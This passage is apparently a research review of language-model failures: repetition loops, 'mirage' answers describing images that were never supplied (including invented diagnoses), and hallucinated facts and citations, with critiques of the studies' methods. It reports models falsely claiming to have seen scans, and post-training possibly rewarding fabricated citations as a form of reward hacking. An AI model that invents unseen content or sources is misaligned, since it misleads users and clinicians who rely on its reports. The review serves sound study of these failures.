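After an alarm, the program can insert an instruction to conclude and give the answer. With one 7B model, this ended the reasoning in 88% of looping cases, compared with 80% when the program waited for sentences to repeat. These figures don't measure whether the answers were right. A false alarm could cut off reasoning that was about to succeed.

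### Deleting the loop from the stored context

While a model writes, the software keeps a *KV cache* of every earlier token's "keys", which the attention heads use to set their weights, and "values", which they mix using those weights. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoopGuard* that some heads narrow their attention to the most recent text during a loop. Each repeat adds near-copies to the cache, which keeps attention on the repeated text. Some programs save memory by deleting the entries that receive the least attention. In a loop, this can preserve the repeats and discard the rest of the context.

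LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses easily, and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the store. It keeps the first 32 tokens, where the instructions begin, and a small sample of the remaining text. The deleted text stays in the output, but the model can no longer attend to it.

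The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, on prompts designed to cause loops. The models looped in 93.5% to 100% of cases with the full store and in 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. Timing mattered in a comparison of versions, where constant pruning left 79.8% of cases looping and a trigger based on confidence alone left 35.4%, compared with 1.3% for the complete method.

These were extreme conditions. One set of prompts told the model to draft, correct, expand and repeat, which is close to telling it to loop. LoopGuard also triggers at the same levels of word variety and compressibility that the researchers used to define a loop, so a large drop in loops was likely. They did not report whether the answers were correct after LoopGuard stepped in, though on a separate question-answering test it scored slightly higher than the full store (53.6 against 50.5). They acknowledge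 that LoopGuard can miss text that repeats an idea in different words. So it would probably act too late, or not at all, on the loops of meaning that precede repeated wording.

### Does a loop mean that the model has no next step?

A model may loop because it has no productive next step and does not stop or admit that it is stuck. The higher loop rates on hard problems fit this explanation. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from tests that asked four of Google's Gemma 4 models for eight factual lists. The models looped in 51 of 512 answers, all of them lists of the constellations or of the episodes of two television series, *Firefly* and *The Wire*. They never looped on the noble gases, US presidents, EU member states, Marvel films or the original 151 Pokémon. The Pokémon list is the longest, so length alone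 does not explain the pattern. One small model named 47 constellations, mostly correctly, then filled the other 41 places with "Volans".

With more room to write, the two larger models often circled around a single fact. One produced thousands of tokens about the title of an episode of *The Wire* and continued even after writing "I am looping". The researchers cut loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new answers by disabling or altering small parts of the models, but in the larger models, many of the remaining failures on long answers became endless self-correction. Missing knowledge is a likely explanation, since suppressing repetition cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know, but the researchers did not separately test which facts the models knew.

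Reasoning models can also loop when they have nothing left to work out. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it.

In many other cases, a useful step was available but less probable than going back. Liquid AI retrained its model only on the token that begins a loop, teaching it to prefer other words that were already plausible there. This lowered the loop rate on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%. A similar procedure lowered the rate in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1%. Test scores rose in both models, although the training taught them no new mathematics, so they must already have been able to solve some of the problems on which they had looped.

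Lazaridis and colleagues repeated this training on Qwen3.5-4B and checked whether the answers ended. Of 400 answers, 181 had looped before the training and none did afterwards, but 113 of those 181 (62%) still reached the token limit. Some of the 113 may have just needed more tokens, since 45% of the answers that had not looped before also reached the limit. The higher rate among answers that had looped suggests that others were still stuck, though with less repetition.

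Models that go in circles can still reach a correct answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines looping broadly, including any answer with more than 20 self-corrections. Replacing an earlier reward method with one that scores individual steps cut looping on AIME problems from 48.1% to 26.5% of answers. Accuracy stayed near 53% for answers without loops but rose from 24.2% to 42.5% for answers with them. Overall accuracy therefore rose from about 39% to 50%.

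Loops in reasoning, like those in other text, can start whether or not information is missing. A model that lacks a fact is more likely to output "I don't know" if its training rewarded such answers.

### Larger and newer models

The strongest closed models that Duan and colleagues tested rarely repeated sentences. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in 2 of the 700 tasks with reasoning on, and in none with it off. Their digit-loop rates were 4% to 7%, but these may count some correct answers as loops. Both models date from 2025, and there seem to be no published loop rates for newer frontier models.

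The problem seems to persist elsewhere. In *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes how "5.4-mini" kept recommending a program called Repotoire while noting each time that it was a duplicate. This single anecdote doesn't show how common the problem is. *Jais 3* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models, reports applying Liquid AI's kind of training to all six models, including one with 375 billion parameters. It points out that when a model works as an agent, one looping call can stall the whole task.

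## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

Most current chat models are *vision-language models*, which accept images as well as text. If a user asks about a photograph but the upload fails, the model receives only the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond in this situation. They call an answer a *mirage* if it describes an image the model never received and shows no sign of doubt.

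Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images such as X-rays, licence plates, paintings and satellite pictures. The researchers sent each question as plain text, without an image or any other instructions, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, more than 60% of the answers were mirages. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and said there were exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

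GPT-5 also judged the answers, counting as a mirage any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. A one-word answer of "Mars" would therefore count the same as a paragraph about the planet's reddish surface.

Small changes in wording raised the rate. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. Developers often use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. The models noticed the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than in the interfaces for programmers, which suggests that the chat versions have extra safeguards. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back. This is a harsher test than a forgotten attachment because the prompt gives the model false information, though a failed upload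 could also leave a prompt that lists a missing image.

### Diagnoses from scans that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide. They repeated each request 200 times, always saying there was one attachment but never supplying it. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered both. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

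A sensible guess would share this bias towards disease, because people who photograph a mole and ask for a diagnosis probably have worrying moles more often than average. The error is to present the guess as a finding. Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. For example, GPT-5 wrote a formal report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality.

The danger is greater when a model is one part of an automated system. If the image never reaches the model, clinicians and later programs still get an ordinary-looking report and may have no reason to check whether the model received a scan.

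### Why a question can stand in for an image

One question in Phantom-0 is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The wording implies that there is a chest X-ray and that it shows a fracture. The model only has to name the type, and a broken rib is an obvious guess. Once the model has written "The X-ray shows", those words also make a description the natural continuation.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does little to prevent this. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their average training penalties is

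H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is what remains when the image V is known too. If the question nearly settles the answer, the difference is small. Suppose that the answer to one kind of question is "yes" 90% of the time, and that the image always settles it. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of

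−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

A model that reads the image perfectly has a penalty of 0. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a model that ignored the image would have a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. This penalty is smaller when answers are more predictable, so training on predictable questions does less to teach the model to use images.

Training data also normally include the image with every question about an image, so nothing in training determines what the model should write when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves as if it were averaging over the images that usually come with such a question:

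p(answer | question, no image) ≈ sum over images of p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

They assume this and have not measured it. The assumption would help explain the medical results, because image collections contain many images that someone kept because they showed something notable. It does not require the model to form anything like an internal picture.

### Correct answers without the image

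A model can also choose the right answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, and removed the images without changing the prompts. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Part of this can be explained by guessing. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scored 80% with the scans would score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 62.5% of its usual accuracy.

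The percentages below come from the paper's exact counts for three models and three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA (medicine), and MMMU-Pro (university subjects).

| Benchmark | Model | Correct without images | Correct with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% |
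| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% |

Random guessing would score about 20% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA, which have five options per question, so the models clearly got useful clues from the text. But the paper claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. These counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy rose by 36.7 points on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA when images were added. The counts and the claim may come from different runs.

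The clues include the wording of the question, implausible wrong options and the frequency of different diseases. The models may also have seen some of the test questions in training. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when its prompt included "You are answering questions from the MicroVQA dataset." The name contains no information about any particular slide, but it could make that benchmark's typical answers more probable or help the model recall questions it had seen. The prompts in the main test also named the benchmarks, so the scores without images include this advantage.

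The researchers trained a small, text-only Qwen model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the benchmark, it outscored the large vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, though it had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own questions. The result shows that many ReXVQA answers can be predicted from the text, but it does not show that the other models ignore X-rays.

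GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this notice in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two ways of working, and that the notice makes it more cautious. A simpler possibility is that the notice makes the prompt less like the benchmark text in the model's training data, so it recalls fewer answers. In either case, asking a model to guess underestimates how well it can answer from a benchmark's text alone.

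A model can answer correctly without an image and without claiming to have seen one. Most of these prompts required the model to choose an option, and "The scan is missing, but B is the most likely answer" would be an honest guess. Accuracy scores don't distinguish that response from "The scan shows a bright area on the left, so the answer is B", which is a false report even if B is correct.

The models' written reasoning often took the second form. They described visible features that would lead to the answer they chose, and seldom mentioned the clue in the question. Asadi and colleagues noticed no difference between these descriptions and the ones the models wrote with an image. They judged this by reading the outputs, but it is what one would expect, since the models learned to write both kinds from the same examples. Plausible reasoning about an image is therefore poor evidence that the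 model used it. Without an image, GPT-5 sometimes went into endless loops at its highest reasoning setting, so the researchers used a lower one.

They also propose a way to clean a benchmark, which is to delete every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions. Luck accounts for a good part of that. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on

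1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to a mixed set of questions with five models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, while random guessing would have flagged 70%. (GPT-5.5 left most of its responses empty, which lowers the first figure.) On open-ended questions, where luck hardly helps, it flagged 17.5%.

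### Missing-image tests in laboratory documents

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests, describes a test in which the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. OpenAI repeated the test on GPT-5.2 for its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| System card | Model | Prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | o3 | All | 87% |
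| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | All | 9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Strict output rules | 34.3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Strict output rules | 88.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Lenient output rules | 34.1% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Lenient output rules | 54% |

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 followed training aimed at this fault, in which OpenAI removed important content from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The later increase from 9% to 34% may not be real, because the August card counts responses classed as deceptive, while the December card counts any attempt to answer.

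GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 took the same test, so the increase between them is harder to dismiss. OpenAI attributes part of it to prompts such as "Only output an integer", where GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of reporting the missing chart. Strict format rules can't explain all of it, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the rules were lenient. Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6% of responses, so a model can become less deceptive on average while getting worse at reporting a missing image.

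Later cards give less direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates average deception across conversations representative of ordinary use, so missing images would hardly affect the estimate if they are rare. It also reports that GPT-5.4 was much less likely than GPT-5.2 to ask for more context in a test of health conversations. The image tests in the vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests, not whether it notices that an image is missing.

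Anthropic tests for "input hallucinations", which include inventing the content of something missing from the prompt. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one set of 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview invented the missing content in 6.2% of these prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 8.2%. These rates look much better than GPT-5.2's, but the prompts are not all about images, and an empty placeholder may be easier to notice than a missing chart.

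In an outside test of five models, including Google's, Ahmed and colleagues found that the models on average answered 86% of MicroVQA questions without the image and openly declined almost none. For TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, they answered 33% and declined 49%. Models may be more likely to detect that an image is missing when the question obviously depends on it. The format could also explain the difference, since MicroVQA is multiple-choice and TextVQA mostly is not. Among questions of the same format, the researchers found little relation between how much the image helped and how often the models answered without it.

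Models from 2026 therefore still produce mirages, but readers cannot use the companies' published rates to rank the models, because the companies use different prompts and count different things.

### What a probe can recover when there is an image

A model might also ignore an image it has received, and this would not show in its answer. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

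To get labelled examples for training a probe, the researchers asked the model each question with and without its image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response given with the image *mirage-like*. If the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image, they labelled the response given with the image *non-mirage*. They left out cases where the model gave two different answers, because the image might have informed the answer or merely prompted another invention.

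They also reworded each question four times and looked for pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question led to different labels. This made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic. A linear probe trained on these pairs classified 72% of test examples correctly for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the response scored 65% and 52%. The activations therefore contain a little information about the label beyond what the wording provides.

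Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen. However, the label depends on whether the two responses are alike, and the activations were mostly averages over the words of a response. If each set of activations came from its own response, similar responses would produce similar activations, and the probe could predict the label without detecting whether the model had used the image.

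The label is only a proxy for whether a model used the image. If someone asks whether a chest X-ray shows the lungs, a model that examines the X-ray and a model that ignores it will both answer "yes", and both answers would be labeled mirage-like. A model could also decline to answer when the image is missing but rely on the question's wording when the image is there, and its answer would then be labeled non-mirage. Nobody can identify such cases from the output, and the researchers describe their result as correlational.

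They propose that models sometimes produce mirages by answering from clues in the text, and sometimes by building a false representation of an image and answering from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions usually require the image. They also report that 98% of the mirage-like responses in VQA-RAD were to questions that seemed to need the image. But by their own counts, so were 99% of the non-mirage responses, so the pattern isn't specific to mirages. To test the idea, researchers would have to change the supposed image representation and see whether the answer changes.

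### Training on blank and mismatched images

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model what to do when an image is missing, so Ahmed and colleagues added such cases to the training data. They paired each of 3,000 questions with the valid image, a black image, a similar but wrong image, and an unrelated image. For a question about a chest X-ray, the similar image might be another patient's X-ray and the unrelated one a photograph of a shop sign. The model learned to answer when given the valid image and to decline when given any of the other three. Training Whisper on both spoken stock phrases and noise similarly gave it examples with and without speech.

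The full method, TIDE, first trains the part of the model that passes image information to the language model, so that images match their questions. It then trains adapters on the four kinds of example. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on new questions, averaged over four training runs.

| Image | Failure counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
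| Unrelated | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Similar but wrong | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Across ten models, some trained more than once, the average mirage rate on the three invalid kinds of image was 45% to 88% before training and 3% to 18% after. These rates are probably too high, because in a sample of responses the AI judge found mirages in 39% and human reviewers found them in 25%. In every training run, blank images caused the fewest mirages and similar images the most.

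Blank images are the easy case because the model does not have to compare the image with the question. It can just learn to decline if the picture is black. In a second experiment that supports this, the researchers trained only the adapters, using different examples each time.

| Training examples | Mirages, blank | Mirages, similar | Mirages, unrelated | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
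| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images but hardly changed other mirages. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images did not help much either, so the model needs examples in which the image itself is wrong. Training on valid images alone made mirages far more common than in the original model, perhaps because it taught the model always to give a short, direct answer. Telling the original model to answer directly had a similar effect, raising its mirage rate from 45% to 90%. Strict output rules similarly raised the rate for GPT-5.2.

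A model needs only a rough comparison to tell that a shop sign is the wrong image for a question about an X-ray. When the wrong image resembles the right one, the model has to find a detail that contradicts the question, and there may not be one. For example, if a hospital's software sends the wrong patient's chest X-ray and the question is whether the heart is enlarged, the image looks suitable. The remaining mirages were most common for chest X-rays.

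Learning to decline also made the model refuse valid images. False abstentions ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9% but the model refused 44% of valid images. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 questions arrive with a blank image. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would have these effects:

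mirages prevented: 10 × (0.739 − 0.004) ≈ 7

additional valid images refused: 990 × (0.148 − 0.026) ≈ 121

Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, this lowered false abstentions from 29% to 10%, with mirages at 10%. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate program to block images that do not seem to match the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best filters prevented about as many mirages as training did. But the trained model correctly answered 45% of the questions with valid images, compared with 38% to 40% for the unchanged model with filters, which can only discard answers.

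The paper's theory supports the method less firmly than these measurements do. It proves that a model must use the image to minimise the training penalty, but the proof applies to a different first stage from the one the researchers used. When they tried the version in the proof, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. The first stage they used raised the rate from 45% to 73% on its own, so the method needs the examples of declining.

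A missing attachment is easier to handle than a black picture, because the surrounding software can count the files before the model writes anything. A hospital system could likewise compare the patient's identity in the image file with the one in the request, which the model cannot do from the pixels alone.

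## Questions about facts the model never learned

Software can count the files attached to a message, but it has no comparable way to check whether a language model learned a particular fact. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The question was clear and had one correct answer, but the model had apparently not learned it, so the question only narrowed the output to dates.

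### What facts seen once reveal about errors

To build a chat model, developers first train a *base model* to predict a huge collection of text (*pretraining*), then turn it into an assistant (*post-training*). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors about arbitrary facts, and that these errors persist through post-training because of how developers grade models.

The argument about pretraining begins with an easier task than writing, which is to tell valid statements from errors. Take a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

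error rate ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

For a birthday, there is one valid date and 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The test therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and sorts half of the set wrongly. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is

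2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 0.997, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

Developers cannot list the facts missing from a model's training data, but they can estimate how often questions will concern such facts by counting the facts that appear only once, a method due to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the mentions of birthdays in the training data are for people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated base model guesses those dates and is nearly always wrong. It may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

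The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once and N is the number of examples. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the floor is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for one million. For 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. The paper's summary, that 20% of facts seen once means errors on at least 20%, is therefore an approximation for very large collections. A companion result shows that a calibrated model can get close to s, so the floor is not far below what is achievable.

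The theorem assumes that the answers follow no pattern, that the training text contains no errors, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the last two assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in training, so people who asked mainly about celebrities would see fewer errors.

Calibration is the assumption that matters most for a finished product. Because the formula subtracts δ, a badly calibrated model can fall below the floor, for example by answering "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Training text that includes such replies can also lower the floor, since s counts only examples that give an answer. Consistent with this, when Kang and colleagues labelled unfamiliar questions "I don't know", the model learned to give that reply. GPT-4 was well calibrated on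 multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards, so the theorem constrains base models more than the assistants that people use. In a talk on the paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

Models get some simple questions wrong for reasons other than a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the prompt contained everything it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Declining to answer would be a poor remedy for this kind of error, because a better model can answer.

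### Why guessing wins on most tests

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know", but may still score it below an answer with invented details.

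They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess that is right half the time then scores

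0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1

on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

The grading can matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each of its answers to 70 questions and 10% sure of each of its answers to 30 others, and is right at those rates.

| Rule the model follows | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
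| Always answer | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 | 69.5 | −22 |
| Answer only above 75% | 66.5 | 3.5 | 30 | 66.5 | 56 |

Declining gives up three right answers and avoids 27 wrong ones. Ordinary grading still ranks the guessing model higher.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence target, and they want this done in established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, rather than in another hallucination test. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model and a bold one could each be best, depending on how much errors are assumed to matter. Stating the target makes it possible for one model to be best at every setting, and testers can check whether it declines to answer more often as the target rises.

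A search tool gives the model many of the facts it never learned, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools with access to case databases hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

The argument is weakest in the step from tests to training. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAI's post on the paper that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Test scores affect a model's weights only if developers choose training methods that raise those scores, and the paper does not measure how much developers do this.

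Naboulsi looked for signs of such an effect in invented citations by putting 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but rarely cited ones, and some had no correct source. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised the rate of invented citations by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Asking for a longer answer had a clearly smaller effect, so length alone does not explain this. The models almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it.

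These results are consistent with training that rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase invention most where faking a source was most tempting, and that pattern did not appear. Post-trained models may instead be better at following an instruction to supply citations. The study's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven", and a firmer one would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

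### Objections to the argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the comparison with a student who guesses. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next token. Incentives could then change the style of the text but not the need to generate it. The description of the mechanism is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. Training can make it more probable after some questions than after others, and the error rate does not depend on whether this is called a choice.

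A more technical objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that the 2024 theory behind the 2025 paper defines truth only by what the training documents could contain. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper partly meets this objection by separating valid statements from errors, but to do so it must assume that everything in the training text is valid. It also adds prompts and "I don't know" responses, which the older theory lacked.

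*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. The proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model and a function that gives the correct output for every input. Kalai and colleagues reply with their example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know". The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a mismatch whenever a correct answer exists, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid.

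People may not want a model that declines to answer. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that users would leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, and calls that figure a conservative estimate based on the paper. The paper gives no such estimate. Its 20% is a hypothetical figure for birthdays, and most requests to a chatbot are not for arbitrary facts. The commercial worry is still valid. In the example with 100 questions, the model that declines 30 is far more reliable, but a user who never checks the answers would notice only the refusals.

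### A circuit that declines by default

Post-trained models decline some questions about unfamiliar people. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from 2024. They broke the model's activations down into features that each seem to represent one concept, and mapped which features strengthen or suppress others.

Features that are active whenever the model is replying as an assistant directly strengthen features for being unable to answer. Features for names in general also strengthen a feature for unknown names. Declining is therefore the default, and a familiar name switches it off. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post about a related experiment, summarises the finding as features for known entities suppressing a default refusal.

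Other routes determine the content of the answer. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route led from features for Jordan to "basketball". Another led from the word "sport" and made the names of sports in general more likely. This second route doesn't depend on knowledge of the person, so it can produce a plausible answer even when the first produces none.

The model's default of declining to answer can fail when it recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact requested. For example, a person's name might appear in a thousand training documents that never mention their birthday. In one case, the researchers asked for a paper by a particular author. The model could not name one of the author's papers correctly, but the name was familiar enough to suppress the default, so the model invented an answer. If the circuit works this way in general, invented answers should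 be most common for half-familiar people, since the default covers strangers and the model has learned the main facts about celebrities. The researchers did not measure how the error rate varies with familiarity.

By changing the activity of these features, the researchers could make the model answer questions it had no knowledge of or decline questions it could answer, so the features influence the behaviour. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from a few prompts to one model and the researchers chose cases in which their method had worked. They also could not tell whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a guess based on the names in the question.

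*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found similar evidence in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. It used sparse autoencoders, the technique that Aparin and colleagues applied to Whisper, to find directions in the model's activations that mark whether it recognises an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions affected whether the model refused or invented an answer. The paper tested this in English, and the *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* experiment extended the test to other languages. Asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, the model confidently placed it in Dubai, and steering affected this false belief just as it affected correct ones. The signal tracks whether the model finds something familiar, which is only loosely related to whether its answer is correct.

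### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* tested whether models that reason through a question before answering are more likely to abstain when they cannot answer it. It used more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Only some of them concern unknown facts. Others rest on a false premise or leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about the right dose for a dog.

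The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered correct abstention by 24% on average. It did so even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which such models receive the most training. The researchers made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting the text before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem.

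Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The developers of the Tülu 3 models published a copy after each stage of post-training, so researchers could measure how each stage affected abstention. Imitating good answers and learning from human preferences mostly improved it, except on questions with missing context, where imitation caused a sharp drop. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered abstention again. This stage rewarded only correct answers, which is the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, and it used that grading to update the model's weights. The drop is better evidence for their argument than the design of leaderboards, although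 the researchers only hypothesise that the reward caused it and did not try a different one.

The reasoning often expressed doubt before the model gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so in their final answers. An instruction describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate).

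The comparison covers two open reasoning models from early 2025, so the 24% may not apply to current models. The AI judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

### Rewards for abstention and for stated confidence

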